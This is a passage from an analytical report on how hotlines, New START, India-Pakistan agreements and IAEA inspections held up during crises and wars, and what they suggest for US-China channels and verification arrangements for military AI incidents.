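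The naval agreements with China are also weaker than the Soviet one. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set up meetings but no rules for manoeuvring. Rules followed in 2014, in a non-binding memorandum on behaviour in encounters and a code for unplanned encounters that the navies of the western Pacific adopted together. Kurt Campbell, a senior official under President Biden, complained in 2025 that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road", according to The Watch, a US military magazine. That is too harsh, since China did agree to the 2014 rules on paper. The larger difference from the Soviet case is that Beijing cancelled the consultative meetings in 2022 as a punishment.

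### Why Beijing does not answer

Beijing's seatbelt objection to rules for safe encounters applies to hotlines too, since both make American operations near China's coast less risky. Fortune reports that Beijing also suspects Americans want a hotline to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. Beijing wants to discuss what it calls the "root cause", Washington's failure to respect China's political system and its "core interests". A Chinese minister who took a friendly call an hour after an offence would also weaken the protest, which is why the defence ministry explained its refusal of a call in 2023 by saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

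This reasoning is coherent and explains 2022 well, but it explains 2023 less well, because the intruder that year was a Chinese balloon over the United States.

Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that hotlines suited Washington and Moscow because their forces were roughly balanced, while China, as the weaker power, cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. If the imbalance were the main reason, calls should have become easier as China's forces grew, but Beijing refused calls in 2022 and 2023, after two decades of rapid military growth.

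Michael Swaine puts more weight on procedure in *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a Quincy Institute manual for American officials that draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. He finds that Chinese leaders do not respond until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, what position to take and what outcome they want. Reports from a military incident pass from the front line through a regional command and a defence ministry office to the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission, and the head of the commission's office probably decides whether to inform Xi. Subordinates may delay bad news along the way. Freeman and McFarland add that junior officials are deterred from talking to foreigners without permission because they risk being accused of foreign influence.

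Swaine warns Americans against treating Chinese silence as hostility. An early call between presidents can do harm, because a Chinese president who has not settled on a position may feel he has to take a rigid one to defend his nationalist credentials. Swaine thinks Chinese decisions have probably become quicker under Xi. His evidence comes largely from simulations whose players did not hold power, so it is a better guide to habits of thought than to what Xi would do.

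Slow procedure is consistent with the delays of 12 and 24 hours in 2001 and 2009, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the Soviet system was also highly centralised and its leaders used their hotline. Freeman and McFarland point to Chinese strategic writing, which treats a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage. A government with that aim may keep silent even after it has settled on a position, in which case waiting will not help.

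The successful call in 2020 suggests that Beijing wants to talk when it needs reassurance more than it wants to protest. At the time, it believed that an American attack might be imminent. Unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about this fear, so Milley knew what to address.

### Hotlines for AI incidents

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington published separate proposals in September 2026, which Reuters summarised in a report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang fears that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. He wants a dedicated military line on which one side could tell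 the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The option of replying "under investigation" addresses Swaine's explanation well, because officials could send that reply before their leaders had agreed whom to blame. The weakness of Jiang's plan is that it creates another military line, the kind Beijing has refused to answer. In the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao advises against rushing into substantive military dialogues and sees more room on the civilian side. The channel announced in September came out of talks led by the US Treasury, which may help, but neither government has said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

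Sun's proposals are administrative. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides need designated contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he added that they should name the responsible departments and specify which incidents require notice, and his colleague Zhou Bo asked for clear conditions for making contact. These details may matter more than the hotline itself. If Xi had approved a list of incidents in advance, an official who sent an alert would be following an order instead of taking a risk, as he would be today. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers already work roughly this way. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl similarly recommends a shared list of failure types and a standard procedure for cases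 in which a military AI system has unintended effects.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to write the definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, with technical and industry representatives in its subgroups. The reviews would resemble the yearly meetings of the American and Soviet navies, but the dialogue is modeled on the maritime consultations with China. Beijing has cancelled those consultations in the past, so they would need to persuade it not to cancel the new dialogue too.

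Freeman and McFarland favour a text line, an idea they take from Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks. The recipient could acknowledge a message without formally replying, so a junior officer could confirm that it had arrived without committing China to anything. Ruhl also thinks engineers could more easily protect a text-only channel against wartime damage. This proposal deals most directly with the problem of centralised decisions, and AI has strengthened the case for it, because software can now imitate a minister's voice. Kahl wants both governments to promise never to fake official communications with AI and to agree on ways to authenticate text and voice. But an acknowledgement does not guarantee a substantive response. The Chinese crew in 2016 also acknowledged the American messages, but left with the drone, and China took five days to return it.

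A hotline could be more useful when neither government is to blame. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, imagines a criminal or terrorist group attacking one country and making the attack appear to come from the other. Beijing would then gain from answering, much as it did in 2020. Chan suggests using the channel regularly between emergencies to keep it in practice. That is sensible, though Sedney's holiday greetings suggest that regular use does not guarantee an answer in a crisis.

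Sisson's proposal would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. It comes closest to meeting the seatbelt objection because it restricts conduct, as a speed limit does. It might also appeal to Chinese negotiators, who, according to Swaine, resist improving crisis management unless the talks also cover what causes crises. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed either proposal, and it would be hard for each to check that the other was complying.

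None of these ideas would help much if Beijing stayed silent to gain leverage. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that an alert system is easily achievable, and that the question is whether the two sides would use it effectively. Speed is a separate problem, because leaders might have minutes to decide whether an AI-run intrusion was an attack, while the existing defence link allows two days for arranging a call. A faster line would help only if both governments had already instructed their forces and automated defences to hold back while waiting for a reply, which is much harder to promise than a hotline.

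## The suspension and expiry of New START during the war in Ukraine

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited their long-range nuclear forces and let each side inspect the other's bases, whereas hotlines and rules for ships don't limit weapons. The United States and China have no AI agreement of this kind, but they might later sign one, such as a verified limit on compute. New START is a close analogy for what a proxy war would do to that treaty, because it was in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and the United States armed the Ukrainians. American and Russian forces never fought each other, and a direct war would probably do more damage.

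### Limits and checks

Under New START, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in service. The limit of 800 stopped either country from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers and loading them quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) counts each bomber as one warhead, however many it can carry.

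The two countries checked each other in four ways. Twice a year they exchanged databases of their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, with an identifying number for each missile and bomber. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile moving to another base, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors visited at short notice to check the database. They could pick one missile and count its warheads, though the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side also watched the other with national technical means, mainly satellites, and Article X prohibited interfering with those or hiding weapons from them.

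The checks depended on one another. Both countries collect most of their information with their own satellites and sensors and use exchanged data and inspections to confirm it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. A satellite can find a missile silo but cannot count the warheads under the missile's nose cone. The database gave a number for each missile, and inspectors chose which missile to open, so any false number risked being exposed. The negotiators even specified that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026).

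The rule protecting satellites is much older than New START. As the arms control scholar Michael Krepon pointed out, Washington and Moscow first agreed to it in 1972, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and its companion agreement on offensive weapons. Later treaties repeated it.

### How the checks stopped

Inspections stopped first, in March 2020, when the two governments agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. There had been 328 in nine years. The other checks continued, even in the first months of the war. On 1 March 2022, five days after the invasion began, both governments published updated force totals, and they were still notifying each other of launcher movements, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The United States paused a separate dialogue on nuclear stability, which was the obvious place to discuss a successor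 treaty.

The United States ended the pandemic pause in inspections in June 2022 and gave notice of an inspection in August. Within a day, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, and Moscow said it needed one because travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Washington replied that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites and that Russian inspectors were free to come. The pandemic had made this step easier for Moscow, because refusing to restart inspections was less conspicuous than expelling inspectors in the middle of a regular programme.

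The treaty had a commission for settling such disputes, which planned to meet in Egypt in November 2022. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), Russia postponed the session four days before it was due to start, blaming "the extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations", and then refused to set a new date. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and a week later it stopped sending the notifications the treaty required.

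The United States responded in stages. When Russia confirmed that it would not supply the data due on 30 March, Washington withheld its own, though it voluntarily published its totals in May. From 1 June it also withheld notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. American and Russian officials had met the week before, but Moscow "refused to change their current course", a US official said in Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes the countermeasures as proportionate, reversible and intended to bring Russia back into compliance, which they failed to do. Washington lost little information by taking them, since Russia was already sending almost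 none, but they left no treaty exchanges for either side to build on.

### The two governments' reasons

Russia argued that it could suspend New START because the United States had committed a material breach. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) traces Russia's main complaint to years before the war. The United States had removed 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers from the nuclear count by converting them, and Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. The United States replied that it had displayed the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it. Russia also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, another ground for suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention. The United States called the suspension invalid and said Russia still had to obey the treaty.

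New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Putin stressed that Russia was not withdrawing, probably because he could reverse a suspension by announcement, while the US Senate would have to approve the treaty again if it had ended.

The political reason was the war. The Russian foreign ministry accused Washington of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and said it was cynical to ask to inspect Russian bases while Ukraine was trying to strike them with American help. The complaint has some merit, because what an inspector learns about a base could help someone attack it. A government at war would have the same objection to foreigners counting chips in its data centres. But Ukraine first struck Russia's strategic bomber bases in December 2022, four months after Russia closed them to inspectors, so the attacks cannot explain the original refusal.

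Putin's conditions for returning suggest a different motive, since he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and future talks to cover the British and French arsenals. Heather Williams, a nuclear policy specialist quoted by Bugos, concluded that Russia had probably tried to use New START as leverage over Ukraine, without success. China had used a similar linkage when it suspended talks in 2022, but Russia applied it to a ratified treaty. The United States therefore had firmer grounds for complaint, though it still had no way to make Russia comply.

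American officials wanted to keep nuclear arms control separate from other disputes with Russia. Secretary of State Blinken offered to discuss limits with Russia "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". But his government had itself linked the two when it paused the stability dialogue because of the invasion, though it left the treaty in place. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, rejected the separation on principle in 2023, arguing that it let Americans choose the subjects they cared about and ignore the ones that mattered to Russia.

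### What outlived the suspension

Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and as far as American intelligence could tell, it mostly did. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The State Department later found no large-scale breach, but judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgement rested on national technical means. The United States stayed within the limits.

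The limits held, at least roughly, for three years without inspections or exchanged data. That is encouraging, but neither country had much reason to break them quickly, because nuclear forces change slowly and both had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the limits would last. A government under a limit on AI compute would be more tempted to break it, since chips improve every year and a data centre takes far less time to build than a submarine.

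Notices of missile launches have outlasted New START's limits. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to warn each other before test-firing long-range missiles, and a 1989 agreement covers major exercises. Neither depended on New START. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices, and CFR reported that the two countries still shared them when the treaty expired. Each side sends them partly to protect itself, since the other might mistake an unannounced launch for an attack. The same motive could keep an AI incident channel open if governments feared retaliation for their own accidents.

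CSIS's *A New Era* points out that the ban on interfering with satellites ended with the treaty in February 2026. The United States and Russia still watch each other's forces by satellite, but without that protection. According to CFR, the rule also reassured both governments about the sensors that warn them of a nuclear attack. If one of those warning satellites stopped working now, analysts could suspect an attack was under way.

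### Informal restraint and the talks of 2026

New START had a ten-year term and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021. It therefore had to end on 5 February 2026, whatever happened in Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied.

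On the day of expiry, Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally observing the limits for another six months. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges "Modernized" Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but no American official did. US officials later denied any informal agreement. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

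By late September neither side had shown any sign of deploying extra warheads or launchers, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). This is weak evidence of restraint. American submarines, for example, could take on more warheads only as each returned to port, which would take many months and be hard for outsiders to see. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, raised another problem in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Without agreed definitions, each government can decide for itself which weapons count, so Russia "can basically do whatever it wants".

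The United States and the Soviet Union had earlier agreed to respect nuclear limits without a treaty in force. The US Senate shelved the 1979 SALT II treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and never ratified it, but both governments said they would respect it. President Reagan abandoned the arrangement in 1986, citing Soviet violations. Each side had checked the other's compliance largely by satellite, and the ABM Treaty still barred interference with those satellites. Any informal restraint in 2026 has no such protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would restore the ban on interfering with satellites, the limits and the data exchanges, but not on-site inspections. Neither the United States nor Russia has adopted it.

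Talks on a replacement stalled, and each side blamed the other. Trump called New START "a badly negotiated deal" that Russia was violating, and promised a better one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, objected that the treaty had left out Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and he wanted any new arrangement to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller. In May the Russian foreign ministry said its dialogue with Washington on strategic stability was temporarily closed. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) reports that in July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, accused the United States of ignoring Moscow's offers because it wanted freedom of action. Peskov said in September that talks should have started "yesterday".

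The only thing resembling a replacement for New START was a declaration from the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, where Trump met Putin as well as Xi. In the text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and made no commitments on arms.

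China's agreement to a dialogue is new, since it had put off its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024. The five main nuclear powers had already issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. That September, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend territory it had seized. Much of the US-China record on AI consists of presidential statements, which are commitments of the same kind.

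### Did the war end the treaty?

One explanation is that the war ended New START. The timing fits, since Russia refused inspections six months into the invasion and announced the suspension three days before the invasion's first anniversary. Russian officials also cited the war. Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control researcher, wrote at the time that whatever insulation had existed between arms control and the wider US-Russian relationship was gone.

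The other explanation is that the war only sped up an existing decline. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, after accusing Russia of deploying one. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and Russia followed in 2021. New START nearly expired in February 2021. Trump had spent the last months of his first term seeking a short extension with new conditions, which Russia rejected, and Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after taking office. PRIO's *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial* goes further, finding that the loss of outdated arms control treaties makes little difference to the nuclear danger.

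The history of the other treaties is good evidence that a successor to New START was in trouble before the war. Russia wanted negotiations to include missile defence and the British and French arsenals, while Washington wanted them to include China and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Peace in Europe would not have resolved these disagreements, and when Washington let Putin's offer lapse in 2026, its stated objections were about those subjects, not Ukraine.

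The war, rather than the decline, probably ended verification. Early in 2022 the two governments were still regularly exchanging data and notifications under New START and were discussing how to restart inspections. Without the invasion, they would probably have done so that year. The war also used up most of the time they had for negotiating a replacement, since they held no sustained talks between the invasion and the expiry date. Even so, the treaty's limits probably ended because of the older disputes and the fixed term.

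The PRIO view understates the harm of losing the treaty's checks. Those who called New START a "zombie" after 2023 were right that it no longer gave either side reliable counts of the other's warheads. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the negotiations, told CFR that without inspections the range of intelligence estimates widens and commanders ask for more weapons, a pattern that worst-case planning would make worse over time.

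## India and Pakistan: agreements that outlasted wars, and one that did not

Unlike the United States and Russia, India and Pakistan have fought each other directly, in four wars since 1960: in 1965, 1971, 1999 (around Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir), and for four days in May 2025. They also came close to war in 2001-02, when both armies massed on the border, and in 2019, when each bombed territory the other held. Both have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998, so their agreements are the best evidence on how direct fighting affects cooperation between nuclear powers. But the analogy with a war between the United States and China is loose, because all four wars lasted less than three months.

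### The promise not to attack nuclear sites

In the mid-1980s Pakistani officials feared that India would bomb the uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The two countries' leaders promised informally in 1985 to leave each other's nuclear sites alone, and Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988. It bars each country from carrying out or supporting any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations, including reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its sites with their latitude and longitude.

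India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations in 1992. India's foreign ministry counted the one on 1 January 2026 as the 35th consecutive annual exchange, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirmed that officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi.

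The record is a little less impressive than it looks, because no list has ever fallen due during a war. Kargil ended in July, the 2019 air strikes came in February and the 2025 war came in May, so each time the governments had at least five months to calm down before the next exchange. The hardest test was 1 January 2002, when they exchanged lists even though gunmen had attacked India's parliament less than three weeks earlier, India had recalled its ambassador, and hundreds of thousands of troops were moving to the border.

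The ban on attacks faced a test in May 2025, and the result is harder to judge. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that India struck air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles" but that both sides tried to avoid escalation, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The agreement probably does not cover air bases, because it protects fuel and radioactive material rather than aircraft. The Kirana Hills are a less clear case. *Why Kirana Hills Matters* (Khan, 2026) attributes the site's sensitivity to its nuclear history and its position near the Mushaf air base at Sargodha.

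India's air force denied in May 2025 that it had hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills. In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the war, said that an Indian loitering munition sent to find radars near Sargodha may have found none and come down in the hills by accident, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026).

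A weapon that searches for its own targets may have hit a nuclear-linked site during a war, and the public explanation took 15 months. This is close to the kind of accident an AI incident channel is meant for. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because it forbids only deliberate damage and does not require either country to report a mistake.

Nobody verifies the lists. Both governments keep them secret, and analysts reported that each left an enrichment plant off its first one. A government that hides a site gives up some protection, since the other side can later say it did not know the site was there, but it may still prefer secrecy. The thirty-five exchanges show that the habit is durable, but they are weak evidence that either government has been honest.

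### How the Indus Waters Treaty works

The partition of British India in 1947 put a border across the Indus river system, leaving Pakistan's farms dependent on rivers that first flow through Indian-held territory. The World Bank brokered nine years of talks, and Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Ayub Khan of Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in Karachi in September 1960.

The negotiators divided the rivers instead of setting shares of each one. India received the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, which carry about 33 million acre-feet of water a year. Pakistan received the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 135 million, according to Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026). India may still use the western rivers for some irrigation and for hydropower plants that store little water.

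A Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country, exchanges data on river flows, inspects projects and is supposed to meet at least once a year. Technical questions that the commissioners cannot settle go to a neutral expert, and legal ones go to a court of arbitration. The World Bank helps to appoint both. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which runs the secretariat for the cases, calls the Bank's role "essentially ministerial".

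Both governments kept to the treaty through the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. India even made its yearly payment towards Pakistan's new canals in 1965. Chatham House (2026) credits the treaty with steadying the wider relationship. But these wars did not severely test the water-sharing itself, because India had few dams on the western rivers that could withhold water, and a war of a few weeks would usually end before a lower flow could ruin a harvest.

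The treaty was in trouble before 2025. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration over the design of two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, while India wanted a neutral expert. The World Bank paused both appointments that December, then made them in 2022. India objected to the parallel proceedings and has boycotted the court since. The commission last met in May 2022, and India asked to renegotiate the treaty in 2023 and again in 2024.

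India's own complaint, according to *India Rejects IWT Ruling, Cites Pakistan Delays* (2026), was that Pakistan used the treaty's dispute procedures to delay Indian hydroelectric projects. Pakistan had reason to object early because a finished dam is very hard to change.

### The suspension and the rulings since

On 22 April 2025 militants killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India said it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance", a status that does not appear in the treaty's text, until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up supporting cross-border terrorism.

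India then stopped sharing data and taking part in the commission. In early May it flushed silt from two reservoirs on the Chenab without notice and briefly held back the river at one of them. Pakistan's Indus commissioner wrote to his Indian counterpart four times about changes in the river's flow, according to Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026). India still sent warnings when floods threatened in August 2025, but it sent them through its high commission (embassy) rather than the Indus commission and described them as humanitarian.

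Pakistan went back to the court of arbitration, which has ruled four times since the suspension:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | India's announcement did not limit the court's power to hear the case |
| 8 August 2025 | India must generally "let flow" the western rivers, and exceptions for hydropower must follow the treaty strictly |
| 15 May 2026 | How much water India's plants on the western rivers may store |
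| 31 August 2026 | The treaty "remains fully in force", and India must limit work on the Ratle plant |

The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025) describes the June 2025 ruling as one on the court's competence, though newspapers often reported it as a decision that India could not suspend the treaty. The judges took up the status of the treaty itself only in April 2026, at a three-day hearing that India did not attend, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026).

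The court's award in August was unanimous. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the court found no provision allowing either country to suspend or end the treaty alone. It rejected every justification it considered, including terrorism, changed circumstances and armed conflict. It also barred India from pouring concrete above set levels at Ratle until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which is due in July 2027.

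The award has changed little. India's foreign ministry called the court "illegally constituted" and said its pronouncements would have "no effect" on Indian projects, according to The Hitavada's *India rejects IWT 'award' by 'illegal' Court of Arbitration* (2026). The court cannot enforce its rulings. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani defence analyst, told Krishnan (2026), in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, that Pakistan had gained only "a moral edge". On 20 November 2026 India's foreign ministry repeated that there was "absolutely no change" in its position.

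Most of the water still reaches Pakistan because India cannot yet stop it. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) reported that projects able to store or divert large amounts are years away. India has invited bids for a tunnel that would move about 1.9 million acre-feet a year out of the Chenab, which is roughly 1.4 per cent of the western rivers' combined flow but a larger share of the Chenab's.

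### The hotline and the notices

India's and Pakistan's directors general of military operations, who run each army's current operations, have had a hotline since the 1971 war. Officers on each side normally speak every week. The two sides used the hotline during the Kargil war, and in February 2021 the directors used it to renew a ceasefire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

In May 2025 the hotline helped to end the war, though it had not prevented it. India's director, Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to contact his counterpart after India's first strikes on 7 May to explain them, and that Pakistan had "brusquely" refused. Three days later, after Indian missiles had hit several Pakistani air bases, Pakistan asked for a call. By India's account, the Pakistani high commission in New Delhi made the request at 12.37 pm because Pakistani officers were having technical trouble with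 the hotline. The directors spoke at 3.35 pm and agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5 pm. Both sides reported violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

The countries disagree about how much the call mattered. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and took the credit, and Pakistan thanked him. India maintains that the two generals settled it between themselves. Both accounts could be partly right, since American pressure may have persuaded the governments to stop while the generals worked out when and how. The fighting did not slow after the two sides made contact, though. Chauhan said Sargodha remained an approved target even after Pakistan asked for talks, because India wanted to deliver the last strike.

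India and Pakistan also warn each other of military activity that could look like an attack. A 1991 agreement requires notice of large exercises and keeps the biggest ones away from the border. A 2005 agreement requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. Neither government routinely publishes these notices, so it is hard to tell whether they continued throughout 2025.

This system does not handle accidents well. In March 2022 India mistakenly fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. The 2005 agreement did not apply, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline to warn it, and India admitted the mistake publicly only two days later. The hotline was working, officers used it every week, and India and Pakistan were at peace, so the episode is discouraging for a US-China incident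 channel. Officials who have just made a dangerous mistake may be slow to tell a rival about it, even if they have the equipment to do so.

### Why the lists continued and the water treaty stopped

| | Nuclear site lists | Indus Waters Treaty | Military hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of continuing | Almost nothing | High for India, which must limit its dams | Almost nothing |
| Who gains | Both, about equally | Mostly Pakistan | Both, when both want to stop |
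| Reliance on the other's good faith | Low for the exchange, high for the promise not to attack | High for Pakistan, which is downstream | Low, since each army can see whether firing stops |
| Public visibility | A short statement each New Year's Day | Very high | Low, except in a crisis |
| In 2025 | Continued | Suspended by India | Used to arrange the ceasefire |

India probably suspended the Indus Waters Treaty but not the exchange of nuclear lists mainly because the treaty benefits Pakistan more than India. India lies upstream and keeps the eastern rivers with or without the treaty, so it lost very little by suspending it, and Pakistan could not retaliate in kind. Refusing to exchange nuclear lists would have hurt both countries equally, so it would not have worked as a punishment.

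Pakistan's behaviour supports this explanation. The day after India's announcement, Pakistan claimed the right to hold all its agreements with India in abeyance, including the 1988 one, but eight months later it handed over its list as usual. The two countries also still exchange lists of the prisoners they hold, which benefits both. In July 2026 Pakistan gave details of 250 prisoners, according to Geo News' *Pakistan and India exchange lists of prisoners* (2026).

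But equal benefit alone does not make an agreement last. The ceasefire on the Line of Control spared soldiers and villagers on both sides, yet it broke down within days of the Pahalgam attack. A ceasefire requires thousands of soldiers to hold their fire every day, whereas two diplomats exchange the nuclear lists once a year.

The water treaty was also a tempting target because most Indians know about it. After the May ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the nation that "water and blood cannot flow together", the German broadcaster DW reported. Few voters know that the nuclear lists exist, so refusing to hand one over would win no public support. We can't separate the effects of publicity and unequal benefit in this case, since the treaty had both. But they probably reinforced each other, because a suspension that frightened Pakistan and did India little harm was also popular.

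The flow of water depended less on India's good faith than the outcry suggested. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, a South Asia analyst, told Krishnan that the suspension gave India more political and psychological leverage than power over the rivers. Pakistan relies on India much more for information. Flood warnings are useful only if they arrive in time, and India could stop sending them without building anything.

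India may also have suspended the treaty because it already wanted a different one. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, attributes the decision partly to India's frustration with the treaty's limits and with Pakistan's resistance to changing them. Indian officials said in July 2026 that the treaty would never work for India in its present form, and that they would consider renegotiating only if Pakistan acted against terrorism, according to NDTV's *Pak's "Victim Card" On Indus Waters Can't Change India's Decision*. If they mean it, Pakistani action against terrorism would lead to negotiations for a new treaty rather than restore the old one. The Pahalgam attack therefore explains the timing of the suspension better than the decision to suspend. The war with Pakistan began two weeks after the suspension, so it cannot have caused it, but it made a quick reversal much less likely.

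India and Pakistan have never had to exchange their nuclear lists during a long war. Diplomats hand over the lists, and the two countries had no diplomatic relations from the 1971 war until 1976. If a future war closed both high commissions over a New Year, the governments would have to find another way to deliver the lists, probably through a neutral country.

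## Nuclear inspectors in war zones: Ukraine and Iran

India and Pakistan tell each other where their nuclear sites are but don't let each other inspect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, does carry out inspections, and in recent years war has reached two of the countries where it works. In Ukraine its inspectors have kept working, even at a power plant on the front line. In Iran they stopped on the day the bombing began in June 2025 and have never returned to the damaged sites. These cases are the best evidence on whether on-site checks of any kind, including inspections of data centres, could continue during a war. The analogy is moderately close. Data-centre inspectors would face much the same danger, but the IAEA is a third party, and neither Ukraine nor Iran had a right to inspect its attacker in return.

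### How safeguards work

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's 1974 agreement requires the government to report its nuclear material, supply design information for its facilities and let inspectors check both, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

Inspectors weigh and sample the nuclear material and compare the results with the operator's books. They then close the containers with seals that reveal tampering, and often leave cameras running in the storage rooms. On the next visit they can check the seals and the footage instead of measuring everything again. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge." If a seal breaks or a camera stops, the earlier measurement no longer proves much, and they need a new count. Even a new count may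 not be enough, because it shows only what is in the room now. If the total is short, they have to work out from the operator's records where the rest went.

Gaps between inspections matter most for material close to weapons grade, since a state could quickly turn it into a bomb. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month (Liechtenstein 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

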